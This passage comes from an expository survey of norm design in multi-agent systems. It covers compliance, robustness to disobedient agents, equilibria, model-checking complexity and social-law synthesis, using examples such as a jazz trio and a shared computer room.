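The same idea works for the 100 workers and two tasks. If everyone must work on task 1 when fewer than 80 others do, and on task 2 otherwise, the only legal profile is (80,20). If fewer than 80 workers are on task 1, everyone on task 2 is breaking the rule, and if more than 80 are, everyone on task 1 is breaking it.

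This table counts the legal joint actions for the trio under each norm:

| What the trio does | Joint actions | Published norm | Completed norm | Own instrument only | No idling, no doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All idle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Some play and some idle | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each plays their own instrument | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each instrument, but swapped | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
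| All play, but two or three share an instrument | 21 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Conditions can therefore replace names if it doesn't matter who does what. But like "exactly one train goes", the anonymous rule is hard to follow without coordination. If each player picks one of the three instruments at random, the probability that all three choices differ is 6/27, or about 22%. If the players agreed on instruments beforehand, they would be making a norm with names themselves, like the trains.

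### All or nothing

The completed norm is useful for a different objective. Suppose the trio may decide whether to perform, but a solo or a duo would be embarrassing. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak suggest adding a state for when only some of the musicians play. If all three obey their norm, the trio never enters that state.

A plain norm cannot let the trio choose between all playing and all idling without also allowing other combinations. It would have to permit each player both to idle and to play their own instrument, which makes eight combinations legal, including three solos and three duos. The completed norm permits only the full trio and silence.

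No individual norm, conditional or plain, can both forbid solos and guarantee the concert. To rule out silence, it must forbid at least one player from idling while the other two idle, which leaves that player no option but to play alone. A designer who wants to guarantee the concert therefore has to drop or weaken the first rule on the published list. For example, the norm could require Keith to play the piano whatever happens, Gary to play the bass if someone is on the piano and to idle otherwise, and Jack to play the drums if the others have piano and bass covered and to idle otherwise. The concert is then the only legal outcome, but if Gary disobeys and idles, Keith is left playing alone.

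Conditional norms can also be impossible to obey. In the hall with two doors, suppose agent 1 must use the same door as agent 2, while agent 2 must use a different door from agent 1. Each agent has a permitted action whatever the other does, but no joint action satisfies both rules. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak therefore require at least one legal joint action in every state. Plain norms always allow one, because each agent can take any action on its own list.

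### Rules for whole profiles

A collective norm forbids profiles directly, without saying what any player must do. It resembles a joint prohibition for a named coalition, except that it covers all the agents and depends only on how many take each action. For the trio, it could permit (0,1,1,1) and forbid the other 19 profiles, which rules out both solos and silence. No individual norm can do this in the same way, because it would have to tell a player what to do when the other two are idle.

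Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak can translate either kind of norm into the other, assuming everyone complies. To turn an individual norm into a collective one, the designer lists the profiles of all its legal joint actions and forbids all other profiles. Applied to the completed norm, this gives a collective norm that permits only (3,0,0,0) and (0,1,1,1). The collective norm allows seven joint actions instead of two, because it also permits the five swaps. But both norms permit the same profiles, so the possible next states are the same.

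The other direction takes more care. For the collective norm that permits only (0,1,1,1), it works like this:

1. The designer picks a permitted profile and gives each player a default action that together produce it, such as piano for Keith, bass for Gary and drums for Jack.
2. For every possible choice by the other two, the designer forbids a player each action that would complete a forbidden profile, except the player's default.

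The norm needs a default for situations that one player cannot fix alone. If Gary and Jack are idle, nothing Keith does produces a concert, so without the default the norm would forbid all his actions. The default requires him to play the piano in that case.

The exception doesn't let any forbidden profile through. When the profile is forbidden, a player complies only by playing the default. For the joint action to be legal, all three would have to be playing their defaults, but then the profile would be (0,1,1,1), which is permitted. (The printed proposition equates the legal profiles with the forbidden ones. It should say that they are all the others.)

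### When only some players obey

Individual and collective norms differ when only some agents comply. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak say that a group complies with a collective norm if the remaining agents could still make choices that, combined with the group's, form a permitted profile. One could apply the same test to an individual norm by translating it into a collective one.

Under the plain norm, each player may play only their own instrument. Suppose that only Gary and Jack obey. If Gary plays the bass and Jack the piano, Keith could still complete the profile (0,1,1,1) by playing the drums. Because that profile has permitted numbers, the test would count Gary and Jack as compliant, even though the norm forbids Jack to play the piano.

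Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak's stricter test for individual norms depends on who does what. The group's actual actions must be part of some legal joint action, so Gary must play bass and Jack must play drums.

Under the stricter test, Keith can guarantee the concert by playing the piano. Under the weaker one, Gary and Jack might choose any two different instruments, so Keith cannot know which is missing unless he sees their choices first. The same is true if they obey the collective norm. Both norms lead to the same concert when everyone obeys, but under the norm with names, Keith can also predict what the others will play when he alone disobeys.

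For conditional norms, even the stricter test is quite permissive. Suppose only Keith obeys the completed norm. He may idle, because all three could idle, or play the piano, because all three could play. If he plays while the others idle, he counts as compliant, even though the norm was meant to prevent solos. The all-or-nothing rule therefore prevents solos and duos only if all three obey it.

Requiring Keith's action to fit what the others actually do would avoid this result, but he has to choose at the same time as they do. He could therefore break the norm by playing while they are idle or by idling while they both play. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak suggest that future work could use degrees of compliance, which would depend on how easy a group makes it for the others to fulfil the norm.

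Full compliance has the same odd consequence as for the trains under "not both go". If all three are certain to obey the completed norm, Keith can ensure the concert by playing the piano, and Gary can prevent it by staying idle, but they cannot both succeed.

### Swapped instruments

Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak point out a limit of their approach. If Gary plays the drums and Jack the bass, the profile is still (0,1,1,1), and the system moves to the same state as after the intended concert. The norm still requires Keith to play, because his rule depends only on how many others play each instrument. They admit that this concert should probably not go ahead.

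They reply that the swap at least counts as a violation by Gary and Jack. It does under the completed norm and the plain one, but not under the published list, which leaves both players unrestricted here. Even where the swap is a violation, the next state is still a concert, so the violation can't be detected from that state alone.

Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak propose giving violations consequences by letting violations influence how the system develops. For example, an audience that has heard Jack play the bass might not come to the next concert. The system would then need some record of who played what. A dynamic norm like those Alechina and colleagues use would not be enough by itself, because it updates its memory from the system's states, not from the agents' actions.

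### Legal actions as equilibria

A norm forbids some actions but gives nobody a reason to obey. Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak add a reason by turning each state into a game. A player gets 1 for an action the norm permits, given what the others are doing, and 0 for any other action. They show that the legal joint actions are exactly the game's pure Nash equilibria, where no player can gain by changing only their own action.

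The proof is short. If everyone complies, every player already has the maximum of 1. A player who breaks the norm has 0 and could get 1 by switching to a permitted action, which always exists. Pedersen and colleagues mention a similar correspondence for plain norms but leave out the details.

Silence is stable under the published norm because, while two players are idle, the third gets 1 for idling and 0 for playing. Even a bonus of 100 to each player for a successful concert would not change that, because no single player could produce a concert by starting to play. Under the plain norm, each player gets 1 for playing their own instrument whatever the others do, so silence is not an equilibrium.

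Experiments suggest that people do get stuck in bad equilibria like this. In *Do we all coordinate in the long run?* (Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe, 2023), groups of four chose effort levels from 1 to 7. Each player's pay rose with the lowest effort in the group and fell with their own, so any effort level is an equilibrium if all four choose it. In the low-stakes version, each player earned 0.90 Danish kroner a round if all chose 7 and 0.60 if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned nothing. Only 3 of 38 groups reached the best equilibrium, with everyone choosing 7, in ten rounds, and only 4 of 40 did in fifty. Those players at least had a financial reason to prefer the best equilibrium, whereas the trio's members get the same payoff from silence as from a concert.

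The reward scheme doesn't carry over directly to collective norms. Suppose only (0,1,1,1) is permitted, and everyone gets 1 if the trio produces it and 0 otherwise. Silence is forbidden, but it is still an equilibrium, because no player can get more than 0 by acting alone. The default actions in the translation solve this problem too. With them, Keith gets 1 for playing the piano while the others are idle, so he has a reason to start.

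Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2008), in *Symmetries and the Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibrium*, call a game anonymous if each player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others take each action. Different players may have different payoff functions, so even an anonymous game can represent a norm that names agents. If the rule is the same for everyone, as with "no idling, no doubling", they call the game symmetric.

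Brandt and colleagues also give an anonymous game with three players and two actions. Its only pure equilibrium has player 1 taking one action and players 2 and 3 taking the other. If player 2 or player 3 is the odd one out, the same number of players take each action, but the outcome is not an equilibrium. Similarly, only one of the trio's six ways of producing (0,1,1,1) is legal under the plain norm.

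Economists also model conditional rules with generalized Nash games, in which the actions a player may choose depend on what the others choose. *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel* (2009) attributes the idea to Arrow and Debreu. If all the payoffs were equal, the equilibria of such a game would again be the legal joint actions. But the model treats forbidden actions as unavailable. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (2023) acknowledges that players might choose a combination that breaks the constraints, but sets the problem aside. When the constraints are norms, choosing such a combination is disobedience, which a designer has to plan for.

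Philosophers also describe norms as equilibria sustained by people's expectations of each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to conform to a social norm if they expect others to conform and to think that people ought to. The entry also says that people can obey a norm by avoiding situations where they would have to act on it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. The silent trio complies in much the same way, since nobody has to play until both of the others do.

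## Shared printers and scanners: whose compliance matters

The jazz trio's plain norm guarantees a concert only if all three players obey, so no player matters more than another. Other norms keep working when certain agents disobey but fail when others do. In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) look for ways to describe this difference.

Two common responses to disobedience have limits. A designer can try to make obedience serve each agent's own interests, but this isn't always possible and doesn't help with irrational agents. A designer can also punish violations, but violations may be hard to detect, and penalties are hard to impose across borders. It is therefore useful to know how much disobedience a norm can tolerate.

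Their main example is a conference computer room with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Four agents use it, and each needs certain devices at the same time:

| Agent | Printer | Scanner | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | | Yes |
| b | Yes | Yes | |
| c | | Yes | Yes |
| d | | Yes | |

The agents take turns in order from a to d, then start again at a. Under housekeeping rules that bind everyone, an agent may take only devices it needs, at most one per turn and one of each kind, and must take a needed device if one is free. The norm adds that an agent who has everything it needs must put it all back on its next turn. The objective is for every agent to have everything it needs infinitely often.

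The housekeeping rules as published allow an agent to keep swapping devices without ever holding both. If agent a holds a PC, it may take the printer and put back the PC in the same turn, then swap again on its next turn, and so on forever, while every agent obeys every rule. The example therefore also needs the assumption that agents keep what they hold until they have everything they need.

### Who has to obey

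The norm has the same wording for all four agents, but their needs make some of them more important. This is easiest to see one type of device at a time:

- **Printer:** Agents a and b share it. If either keeps it for ever, the other never gets it, so both must obey.
- **Scanners:** Agents b, c and d share two. If one agent hoards a scanner, the other two can take turns with the second one. If two agents hoard, the third gets nothing, so at least two of the three must obey.
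- **PCs:** Only a and c need one, and there are three, so nobody has to wait.

Agents a and b must therefore comply, along with at least one of c and d. In the terms of Ågotnes and colleagues, {a,b,c} and {a,b,d} are sufficient coalitions, because the objective is achieved if every agent in either one complies, regardless of who else does. The coalition {a,b} is necessary, because the objective fails unless both a and b comply, but it is not sufficient.

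Compliance by {a,b} is not enough. In their counterexample, agent a takes a PC, b takes the printer, and c and d take the scanners, which are all they need. If c and d disobey by never returning the scanners, b waits forever for one. Because b keeps the printer while it waits, a never gets to print either, even though both a and b obey.

These results depend on the disobedient agents still following the housekeeping rules. If c or d could take the printer without needing it, either could block a and b forever. All four agents would then have to obey, and their different needs would no longer matter.

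### Counting the compliers

Identifying critical agents is one way to describe robustness. Another is to count how many agents must comply, for which Ågotnes and colleagues define four terms:

- A norm is k-sufficient if the objective holds whenever at least k agents comply, whichever they are.
- It is k-necessary if the objective fails whenever fewer than k agents comply.
- It is k-robust if it is both, so that the objective holds exactly when at least k agents comply.
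- Its resilience is the largest number of disobedient agents it can tolerate, whichever they are.

With n agents, the resilience is n minus the smallest k for which the norm is k-sufficient. It is undefined if the objective fails even when everyone complies.

In the computer room, the norm works if all four agents comply and fails if fewer than three do. If exactly three comply, it works only if they are {a,b,c} or {a,b,d}. The norm is therefore 3-necessary and 4-sufficient, but not k-robust for any k. Its resilience is 0 because a single disobedient agent could be a or b, and the norm would then fail.

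Two variants of the example behave differently. In one, agent a has left, and in the other, all four agents are present but each needs only a PC.

| System | Who must comply | k-robust? | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | a, b, and c or d | No | 0 |
| Without agent a | Any two of the three | 2-robust | 1 |
| Everyone needs only a PC | Any two of the four | 2-robust | 2 |

Without agent a, nobody competes with b for the printer, so only the scanners are scarce. If everyone needs only a PC, two hoarders still leave one PC for the other two agents to share, but three hoarders leave none. In general, if n agents each need one of m identical devices, and m is smaller than n, the norm still works with up to m − 1 hoarders, so at least n − m + 1 agents must obey.

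In both variants, only one type of device is scarce, so one number is enough to describe who must obey. In the original room, two types are scarce, and a different group of agents competes for each. Both a and b must obey because of the printer, and two of b, c and d must obey because of the scanners. No single number for the whole population captures both conditions.

A head count is always adequate if extra compliance never does harm and the agents are interchangeable, meaning that swapping any two of them doesn't change the system, the norm or the objective. Only the number of compliers can matter then. This requires an objective that doesn't name anyone. In the workforce example, Pedersen and colleagues found that it matters who complies because their objective concerns what one particular coalition can do. But a head count can also work when agents aren't interchangeable. Once agent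 a is removed, agents b, c and d still have different needs, but a head count works because they compete only for scanners.

If a norm still works whichever single agent disobeys, no agent is indispensable, so the only necessary coalition is the empty one. A single indispensable agent reduces the resilience to 0, however many others the system could do without.

Counting disobedient agents also differs from counting violations. Ågotnes and colleagues mention a logic by French and colleagues for checking whether a property still holds despite a single forbidden step. In the computer room, the objective survives one such step by any agent, but not permanent disobedience by agent a or b. If a keeps the printer for one extra round and then puts it back, b only has to wait longer.

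### Coalition predicates

Many statements about robustness are neither a list of critical agents nor a count of agents. For example, Ågotnes and colleagues describe a system that will not overheat if at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. Here, a broken device counts as an agent that doesn't comply.

Conditions on who complies are written as coalition predicates, which are statements that are true of some sets of agents and false of others. The language has three basic statements about the set of compliers: it is contained in a given set, it contains a given set, or it has at least n members. "Not" and "or" combine these into more complex statements. The abbreviation incl(i) means that agent i is in the set, and nei(C) means that at least one member of C is.

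If S is the set of sensors, R the set of relief valves and a the automatic shutdown, the condition for the system is:

nei(S) ∧ (nei(R) ∨ incl(a))

Suppose the six devices are three sensors, two valves and the shutdown. Any four working devices are enough, because they must include a sensor and one of the other three devices. One device is never enough. Whether two or three are enough depends on which ones work, so deciding those cases requires the predicate and not just a count of working devices.

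The predicate also shows that robustness can sometimes be described without naming individual devices. Any sensor can replace any other, and the valves and the shutdown are interchangeable for this purpose, so the designer needs to know only which of two groups each device belongs to. In the computer room, the corresponding predicate is incl(a) ∧ incl(b) ∧ nei({c,d}), which must name a and b individually because both are indispensable.

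A predicate characterizes a norm's robustness if it is true of exactly those coalitions whose compliance secures the objective. Such a predicate always exists, because the designer can list all of those coalitions. The list has three entries for the computer room and 49 for the six devices, and in the worst case its length grows exponentially with the number of agents.

In the 2009 version of their paper, Ågotnes and colleagues build these predicates into a logic that can express, for example, that an objective holds whichever coalition of at least three agents complies. The logic can also describe agents who start complying later, but not agents who stop, so it cannot express that one group obeys for three steps and another then takes over. Knobbout and Dastani extend this work from who complies to what agents can bring about under different types of obedience.

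### Spare prohibitions

The computer-room norm restricts more agents than it needs to. If the designer exempted d, the norm would still work with a, b and c obeying it. But c would then have to obey, because otherwise c and d could keep both scanners. Because the original norm includes both c and d, it still works if one of them disobeys.

Minimal norms, which contain no prohibition that the designer could drop, generally have this drawback. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that all the agents a minimal norm restricts form a necessary coalition, because if the norm still worked when one of them disobeyed, the designer could have left out that agent's prohibitions. A designer who names agents in order to restrict as few as possible may therefore remove the spare prohibitions that make a norm robust.

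### How much each agent matters

Agents a and b are indispensable, but c and d matter too, since at least one of them has to obey. *Power in normative systems*, a 2009 paper by Ågotnes, van der Hoek, Tennenholtz and Wooldridge, measures such differences with power indices from the study of voting. One of these, the Banzhaf index, counts how often a voter's decision changes the result. Applied to a norm, it counts how often an agent's compliance makes the norm succeed when it would otherwise fail.

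For each agent, there are eight possible combinations of compliers among the other three. Agent a's compliance makes the difference in three of them, when the others who comply are {b,c}, {b,d} or {b,c,d}. By symmetry, b's compliance also makes the difference in three. Agent c's compliance makes the difference in only one, when a and b comply and d does not, and the same holds for d with c and d swapped. The indices are therefore 3/8 for a and b and 1/8 for c and d. In the variant where everyone needs only a PC, each agent has an index of 3/8, because its compliance makes the difference whenever exactly one of the other three complies.

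These numbers treat all combinations of compliers as equally likely. A designer who can estimate each agent's reliability can calculate more specifically. Suppose each agent in the original room obeys with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The objective then holds with probability 0.9² × (1 − 0.1²), or about 80%. If agent a were completely reliable, this would rise to 89%, but if agent c were, it would rise only to 81%. If everyone needs only a PC, the same 90% reliability gives a success rate of 99.6%.

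The authors recommend such indices for finding bottlenecks and single points of failure, so that a designer can spread power more evenly. Computing the indices is #P-complete in general, which places it in the standard class of hard counting problems. No fast general method is known for these problems.

### When more compliance does harm

In the computer room, extra compliance never defeats the objective, because the objective must hold in every possible course of events. Another agent's compliance rules out some courses of events and adds none, so an objective that held in all of them before still holds in those that remain. Ågotnes and colleagues call such objectives universal.

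An existential objective requires only that some outcome be possible, and extra compliance may rule out the only course of events that leads to it. Suppose agent a sometimes has a long print job, and the objective is that it can keep the printer and a PC for five rounds. This is possible if a disobeys the norm and impossible if it obeys. The objective in the 2008 paper's example is stranger, since it requires that b might remain without its devices forever. This is possible if only b complies, because a can keep the printer, but impossible if a, b and c all comply.

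Existential objectives also make it harder to identify indispensable agents. For a universal objective, the largest necessary coalition consists of the agents in every sufficient coalition, as a and b are in the computer room. Ågotnes and colleagues show that this can fail for other objectives, using an example in which agents can reach a goal by two routes. The first route is open and safe if agent a complies. The second is safe if b complies, but it starts with a step that the norm forbids c to take.

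Agent a's compliance is sufficient because it secures the first route whatever the others do. Compliance by b alone also works, because c is then free to open the second route. But {b} is not a sufficient coalition, because the second route closes if c also complies. Agent a therefore belongs to every sufficient coalition, but it is not indispensable because compliance by b alone works without it.

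### How hard robustness is to check

To check that a coalition is sufficient, a designer may have to consider every set of compliers that contains it. If 20 agents are outside the coalition, there are 2²⁰ such sets, or about a million. The problem is co-NP-complete. A single failing set proves that the coalition is insufficient, but no generally fast way to confirm sufficiency is known.

The proof encodes a logical formula as a system of agents. Each variable has its own agent, and a state where the variable is true can be reached only if that agent disobeys. Each combination of obedient and disobedient agents then corresponds to one row of the formula's truth table. The objective is the same formula with "x is true" replaced by "a state where x is true is reachable". It holds no matter which agents comply if and only if the formula is true in every row. Checking whether a formula is true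 in every row is a standard co-NP-complete problem.

For universal objectives, the designer needs to check only the coalition, since extra compliance does no harm. This takes polynomial time. Finding the indispensable agents is also easy, because an agent is indispensable exactly when the objective fails if that agent alone disobeys. With 30 agents, this takes 30 checks. Checking that any 15 of the 30 are enough is much more work if the designer has to try every group of 15, since there are about 155 million.

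| Question | Complexity for objectives in general |
|---|---|
| Is this coalition sufficient? | co-NP-complete |
| Is this coalition necessary? | co-NP-complete |
| Is the norm k-sufficient, k-necessary or k-robust? | co-NP-complete |
| Does this predicate characterize the norm's robustness? | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a norm for which this reliable coalition is sufficient? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The last problem is harder, under standard assumptions, because the designer must find a norm that works for every set of compliers that includes the reliable agents, and even checking a candidate norm is co-NP-complete. With a universal objective, this check takes polynomial time, so the problem is in NP.

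### Robustness when outcomes are random

Fernandez and colleagues use "robustness" differently, to measure how much an agent loses by planning as if it were alone. Their agents all obey the law, but actions can have random results, and the agents may get in each other's way. This measure matters because planning alone is far simpler. With five agents and four actions each, an agent planning alone considers four actions at each step instead of 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

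A system is α-robust if every agent who plans this way still gets at least a fraction α of the reward it expected. The best value of α can be computed as follows:

1. For each agent, find the highest reward it can expect if all the others follow a default policy, such as doing nothing. Record every action that is optimal under this assumption.
2. Let all the agents act at once, using only the actions recorded for them. For each agent, find the combination of choices that gives it the lowest expected reward.
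3. Divide each agent's result from step 2 by its result from step 1. The smallest of these ratios is α.

Fernandez and colleagues tested this with two agents on grids two points wide. When moves never fail and each agent drives along its own lane, α is 1, because each has only one best route and the routes don't cross. When the agents have to change corners, α is low, because each has several equally good routes and some pairs of routes lead to a collision. A law that requires clockwise movement and fixes where each agent changes lanes restores α to 1, as long as moves never fail.

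A law with a high α can still be a bad law, because it may reduce what an agent can earn alone. A speed limit of ten miles per hour, for example, would prevent most interference between cars but make every trip slow. Fernandez and colleagues therefore compare laws by multiplying α by the reward an agent expects when planning alone. A law with an α of 1 and an expected reward of 50 secures a reward of 50. A law with an α of 0.8 and an expected reward of 80 secures 64, so it is better despite the interference.

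Their rule that agents must move slowly to avoid slips shows the same trade-off. It helps when the agents drive in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes and fast moves are unreliable. When they change corners without the clockwise law, the rule slows them down without helping, because they can still choose routes that collide.

A law with an α of 1 can still fail if an agent disobeys it. On the two-by-two grid of points, the clockwise law has an α of 1 when moves never fail. But if the agent in the lower right corner ignores the law and moves up while the other obeys and moves right from the upper left, they collide on the first move. The law therefore has a resilience of 0 for the objective that both agents arrive safely.

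## Checking rules for many named agents

The computer room has only four agents, so a designer can work out by hand what happens when some of them disobey. With 100 agents, the designer needs a program, and there can be too many combinations of actions for it to check. If each agent has three actions, there are 3^100 joint actions, or about 5 × 10^47. In an anonymous system, only the number of agents choosing each action matters, so there are 5,151 profiles.

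Pedersen and colleagues prove that, even when a norm names agents, a program can check whether obedient agents could produce a given profile without going through every permitted joint action. Such a norm might forbid agent 17 from taking action 2 and agent 18 from taking actions 1 or 3. A profile doesn't show who took which action, so it isn't immediately clear whether agents obeying the norm could produce it. The program could record the profile that results from each permitted joint action, but if each of 100 agents has two permitted actions, there are still 2^100 combinations.

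### Two lists of profiles

To check whether a coalition can ensure an outcome in the next step, the program lists the profiles the coalition can produce and those everyone else can produce. It then adds each coalition profile to each of the others' profiles and looks up the next state. The coalition can ensure the outcome if one of its profiles leads to that outcome whichever profile the others produce. With 50 agents on each side and three actions, each list has at most 1,326 profiles, so the program needs at most about 1.8 million look-ups per state.

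The program reuses this test for objectives that cover many steps. For example, to find the states from which a coalition can keep a fact true forever, it starts with all the states where the fact holds. It then removes every state from which the coalition cannot ensure that the next state is still in the set, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. This takes at most one more round than there are states.

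The norm affects only which profiles are on the two lists. Agents who don't obey can divide themselves among the actions in any way. The hard part is finding the profiles that the obedient agents can produce, given each agent's prohibitions.

### Agents and slots

A profile that puts two agents on action 1 and one on action 3 can be pictured as three slots, two for action 1 and one for action 3. An agent can fill a slot if the norm permits them to take its action. The group can produce the profile if three different agents can fill the three slots.

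Philip Hall's 1935 marriage theorem gives the condition for assigning a different agent to every slot. Such an assignment exists exactly when, for every set of slots, the number of agents who can fill at least one of them is no smaller than the number of slots in the set.

The condition is clearly necessary, since one agent cannot fill two slots. To see that it is sufficient, suppose that an assignment fills as many slots as possible but leaves one empty:

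1. List the agents who could fill the empty slot, then the slots they currently occupy, then the agents who could fill those slots, and so on.
2. If the list reaches an agent without a slot, the agents along the chain can each move over by one. This fills an extra slot, which contradicts the assumption that the assignment was the best possible.
3. Otherwise, every agent on the list occupies one of the listed slots, and the empty slot is left over. The list therefore has one more slot than it has agents, and nobody else can fill any of these slots, so the condition fails.

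Slots for the same action are interchangeable, which makes the test much shorter. If a set contains one slot for action 1, adding the other slots for action 1 increases the number of slots without changing who can fill them. The program therefore needs to test only whole actions. For every set E of actions, the condition is:

(obedient agents in the group with a permitted action in E) ≥ (agents that the profile puts on actions in E)

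With three actions, there are seven non-empty sets to test, regardless of the number of agents. For 100 obedient agents, the program works out seven counts and compares them with each of the 5,151 profiles, which takes about 36,000 comparisons.

With two actions, the condition reduces to a range. Suppose 80 obedient workers choose between two tasks, and the norm forbids task 2 to 20 of them and task 1 to another 10. Then the number of workers on task 1 can be anywhere from 20 to 70.

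Names add little work to the test because it depends only on how many obedient agents have each list of permitted actions. With three actions there are seven possible lists, so in any one state a norm can sort 100 agents into at most seven kinds.

### The method with five agents

Pedersen and colleagues illustrate the method with agents a to e and three actions. Agents b, c and d obey the norm, and the program has to find the profiles that c, d and e can produce. The norm forbids agent c from taking action 2 and agent d from taking actions 1 and 2. Agent e can take any action because it doesn't obey the norm.

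Two agents can divide themselves among three actions in six ways, and the condition rules out four of these for c and d:

| Profile for c and d | Can they produce it? |
|---|---|
| (2,0,0) | No, because only c may take action 1 |
| (0,2,0) | No, because neither may take action 2 |
| (1,1,0) | No, because neither may take action 2 |
| (0,1,1) | No, because neither may take action 2 |
| (1,0,1) | Yes, with c on action 1 and d on action 3 |
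| (0,0,2) | Yes, with both on action 3 |

Agent e then adds one to any of the three numbers. From (1,0,1), this gives (2,0,1), (1,1,1) and (1,0,2). From (0,0,2), it gives (1,0,2), (0,1,2) and (0,0,3). Since (1,0,2) appears twice, the group can produce five of the ten profiles possible for three unrestricted agents. Agent b's prohibitions matter only when the program lists the profiles of the other side, agents a and b.

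The formal definition in the 2014 paper contains a slip. It counts the agents who have a forbidden action in the set E, whereas the accompanying text and the algorithm count those who have a permitted action in E. In this example, the printed definition would accept only (1,1,0) and (0,2,0) for c and d, which are both impossible because d has to take action 3. It would reject the two profiles that c and d can produce.

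### Where the method stops working

Pedersen and colleagues conclude that a program can check any formula of their logic in time polynomial in the size of the system and the length of the formula, even if the norm names agents. A formula may include "if C complies", and the program then switches to a different set of obedient agents.

The running time is polynomial in the number of agents only if the number of actions is fixed. For 100 agents, the numbers grow as follows:

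| Actions | Joint actions | Profiles | Sets of actions to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 10^30 | 101 | 3 |
| 3 | About 5 × 10^47 | 5,151 | 7 |
| 5 | About 8 × 10^69 | 4,598,126 | 31 |
| 10 | 10^100 | About 4.3 trillion | 1,023 |

A program could skip the sets of actions and use a standard matching algorithm to look for an assignment, but it would still have to go through the profiles, and with ten actions there are too many profiles.

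The method also requires the system itself to be anonymous. *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* relaxes this requirement by giving each agent a role, so that only the number of agents choosing each action within each role matters. In one example with two types of sensor, the alarm goes off only if enough sensors of each type signal.

The number of profiles for the whole system is the product of the numbers for each role. If 100 sensors with two actions each are split into two roles of 50, there are 51² = 2,601 profiles. If they are split into ten roles of ten, there are 11^10, or about 26 billion. If each sensor has its own role, there are again 2^100 profiles. An earlier version, *No big deal* (2012), therefore limits the claim to a fixed number of roles.

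It is therefore much cheaper to name agents in the norm than in the system.

### Searching for a norm

These methods check a norm that the designer already has. A designer without a norm has to search for one. Suppose there are ten agents with two actions each. In each state, a norm can forbid each agent action 1, action 2 or neither.

| Class of norm | One state | Three states |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 3 | 27 |
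| Non-anonymous | 59,049 | About 2 × 10^14 |
| Non-anonymous, if only the numbers matter | 66 | 287,496 |

The last row counts the ways to divide ten agents among the three options. Checking only these divisions is enough if all ten obey and the objective treats all agents alike, because two norms that assign the same number of agents to each option then have the same effect. If some agents steer or disobey, the designer has to count each group separately. In the workforce example scaled down to ten workers, eight obey without belonging to the coalition, which leaves 45 cases to check instead of 6,561.

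For an objective that concerns only the next step, the designer can simply try every case. With 100 obedient agents and two actions, there are 5,151. (Shi and Naumov's hardness result for one-step games doesn't contradict this, because their games need not be anonymous.)

The search becomes hard when the right choice in one state depends on the choices in others. A system with 20 states and two actions has 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, anonymous norms alone.

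In *Social laws in alternating time* (2007), van der Hoek and colleagues express the designer's objectives as ATL formulas and prove that deciding whether a suitable law exists is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed law, but no known method always finds a suitable one quickly.

*Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) reaches the same result for laws with more elaborate conditions. Its laws assign a formula to an agent and an action, and the agent may take the action only in states where the formula is true. The formula can describe what agents are able to do, so a law could let robot 1 leave its post only if robot 2 can still guarantee a delivery alone. An anonymous law would give every agent the same condition.

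Galimullin and Kuijer show that whenever some formula distinguishes two states, a reasonably short one does too, so conditions like these need not be so long that even writing down a proposed law takes too much time. Checking a law therefore still takes polynomial time, and finding one is still NP-complete. Both results hold even if the designer needs several laws at once.

The search is hard even when names make no difference. Galimullin and colleagues prove that a similar problem is NP-hard using a system with only one agent, where anonymous and non-anonymous norms are equivalent. They encode a logical formula in the system so that the agent can set each variable to true or false. To meet the goal, the designer has to prohibit actions until the agent has one choice left for each variable and those choices make the formula true. Finding suitable prohibitions is therefore as hard as finding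 values that satisfy the formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

### When obedience has a price

So far, prohibitions have cost the designer nothing. In *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, from May 2026, each prohibition has a cost for the agent that must obey it, and the designer pays compensation. The designer also values each desirable property of the system. The best law has the highest profit, which is the total value of the properties it secures minus the payments.

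The paper's example has two agents that share a storage device. An agent applies for control of the storage and then writes its data, and an error occurs if both write at once. Agent 1 has priority at the start. Avoiding errors is worth 30, and ten other properties are worth between 4 and 12 each. A prohibition costs agent 1 ten units and agent 2 fifteen. If the designer knows these costs and pays exactly that much, some of the possible laws compare as follows:

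| Law | Value | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prohibitions | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| Neither agent may apply for control at the start | 74 | 25 | 49 |
| Neither may write while the other has control | 90 | 25 | 65 |
| The same, and an agent with control must write at once | 106 | 50 | 56 |
| Agent 1 may not apply at the start, or write while agent 2 has control | 92 | 20 | 72 |

The first four rows come from the paper. Of the eight laws it compares, the one in the third row has the highest profit, 65. The law in the last row is not among the eight, but its profit, calculated from the same values and costs, is higher than 65.

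However, that law never lets agent 1 use the storage. Of its 92 points, 30 are for properties that hold only because the situation they describe never arises, such as "whenever agent 1 has control, it can write immediately". The law in the second row has the same flaw. It earns more than twice as many points as having no law, even though nobody ever uses the storage under it. Like the jazz trio's silence, this meets the designer's conditions as written but not their purpose.

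The example also gives a new reason to name agents. The third law is a position rule, since each agent must not write when the other has control. The last law singles out agent 1, and five points of its seven-point lead come from agent 1's lower cost. If the agents' costs were swapped, the last law's profit would fall to 62, while the position rule's would stay at 65.

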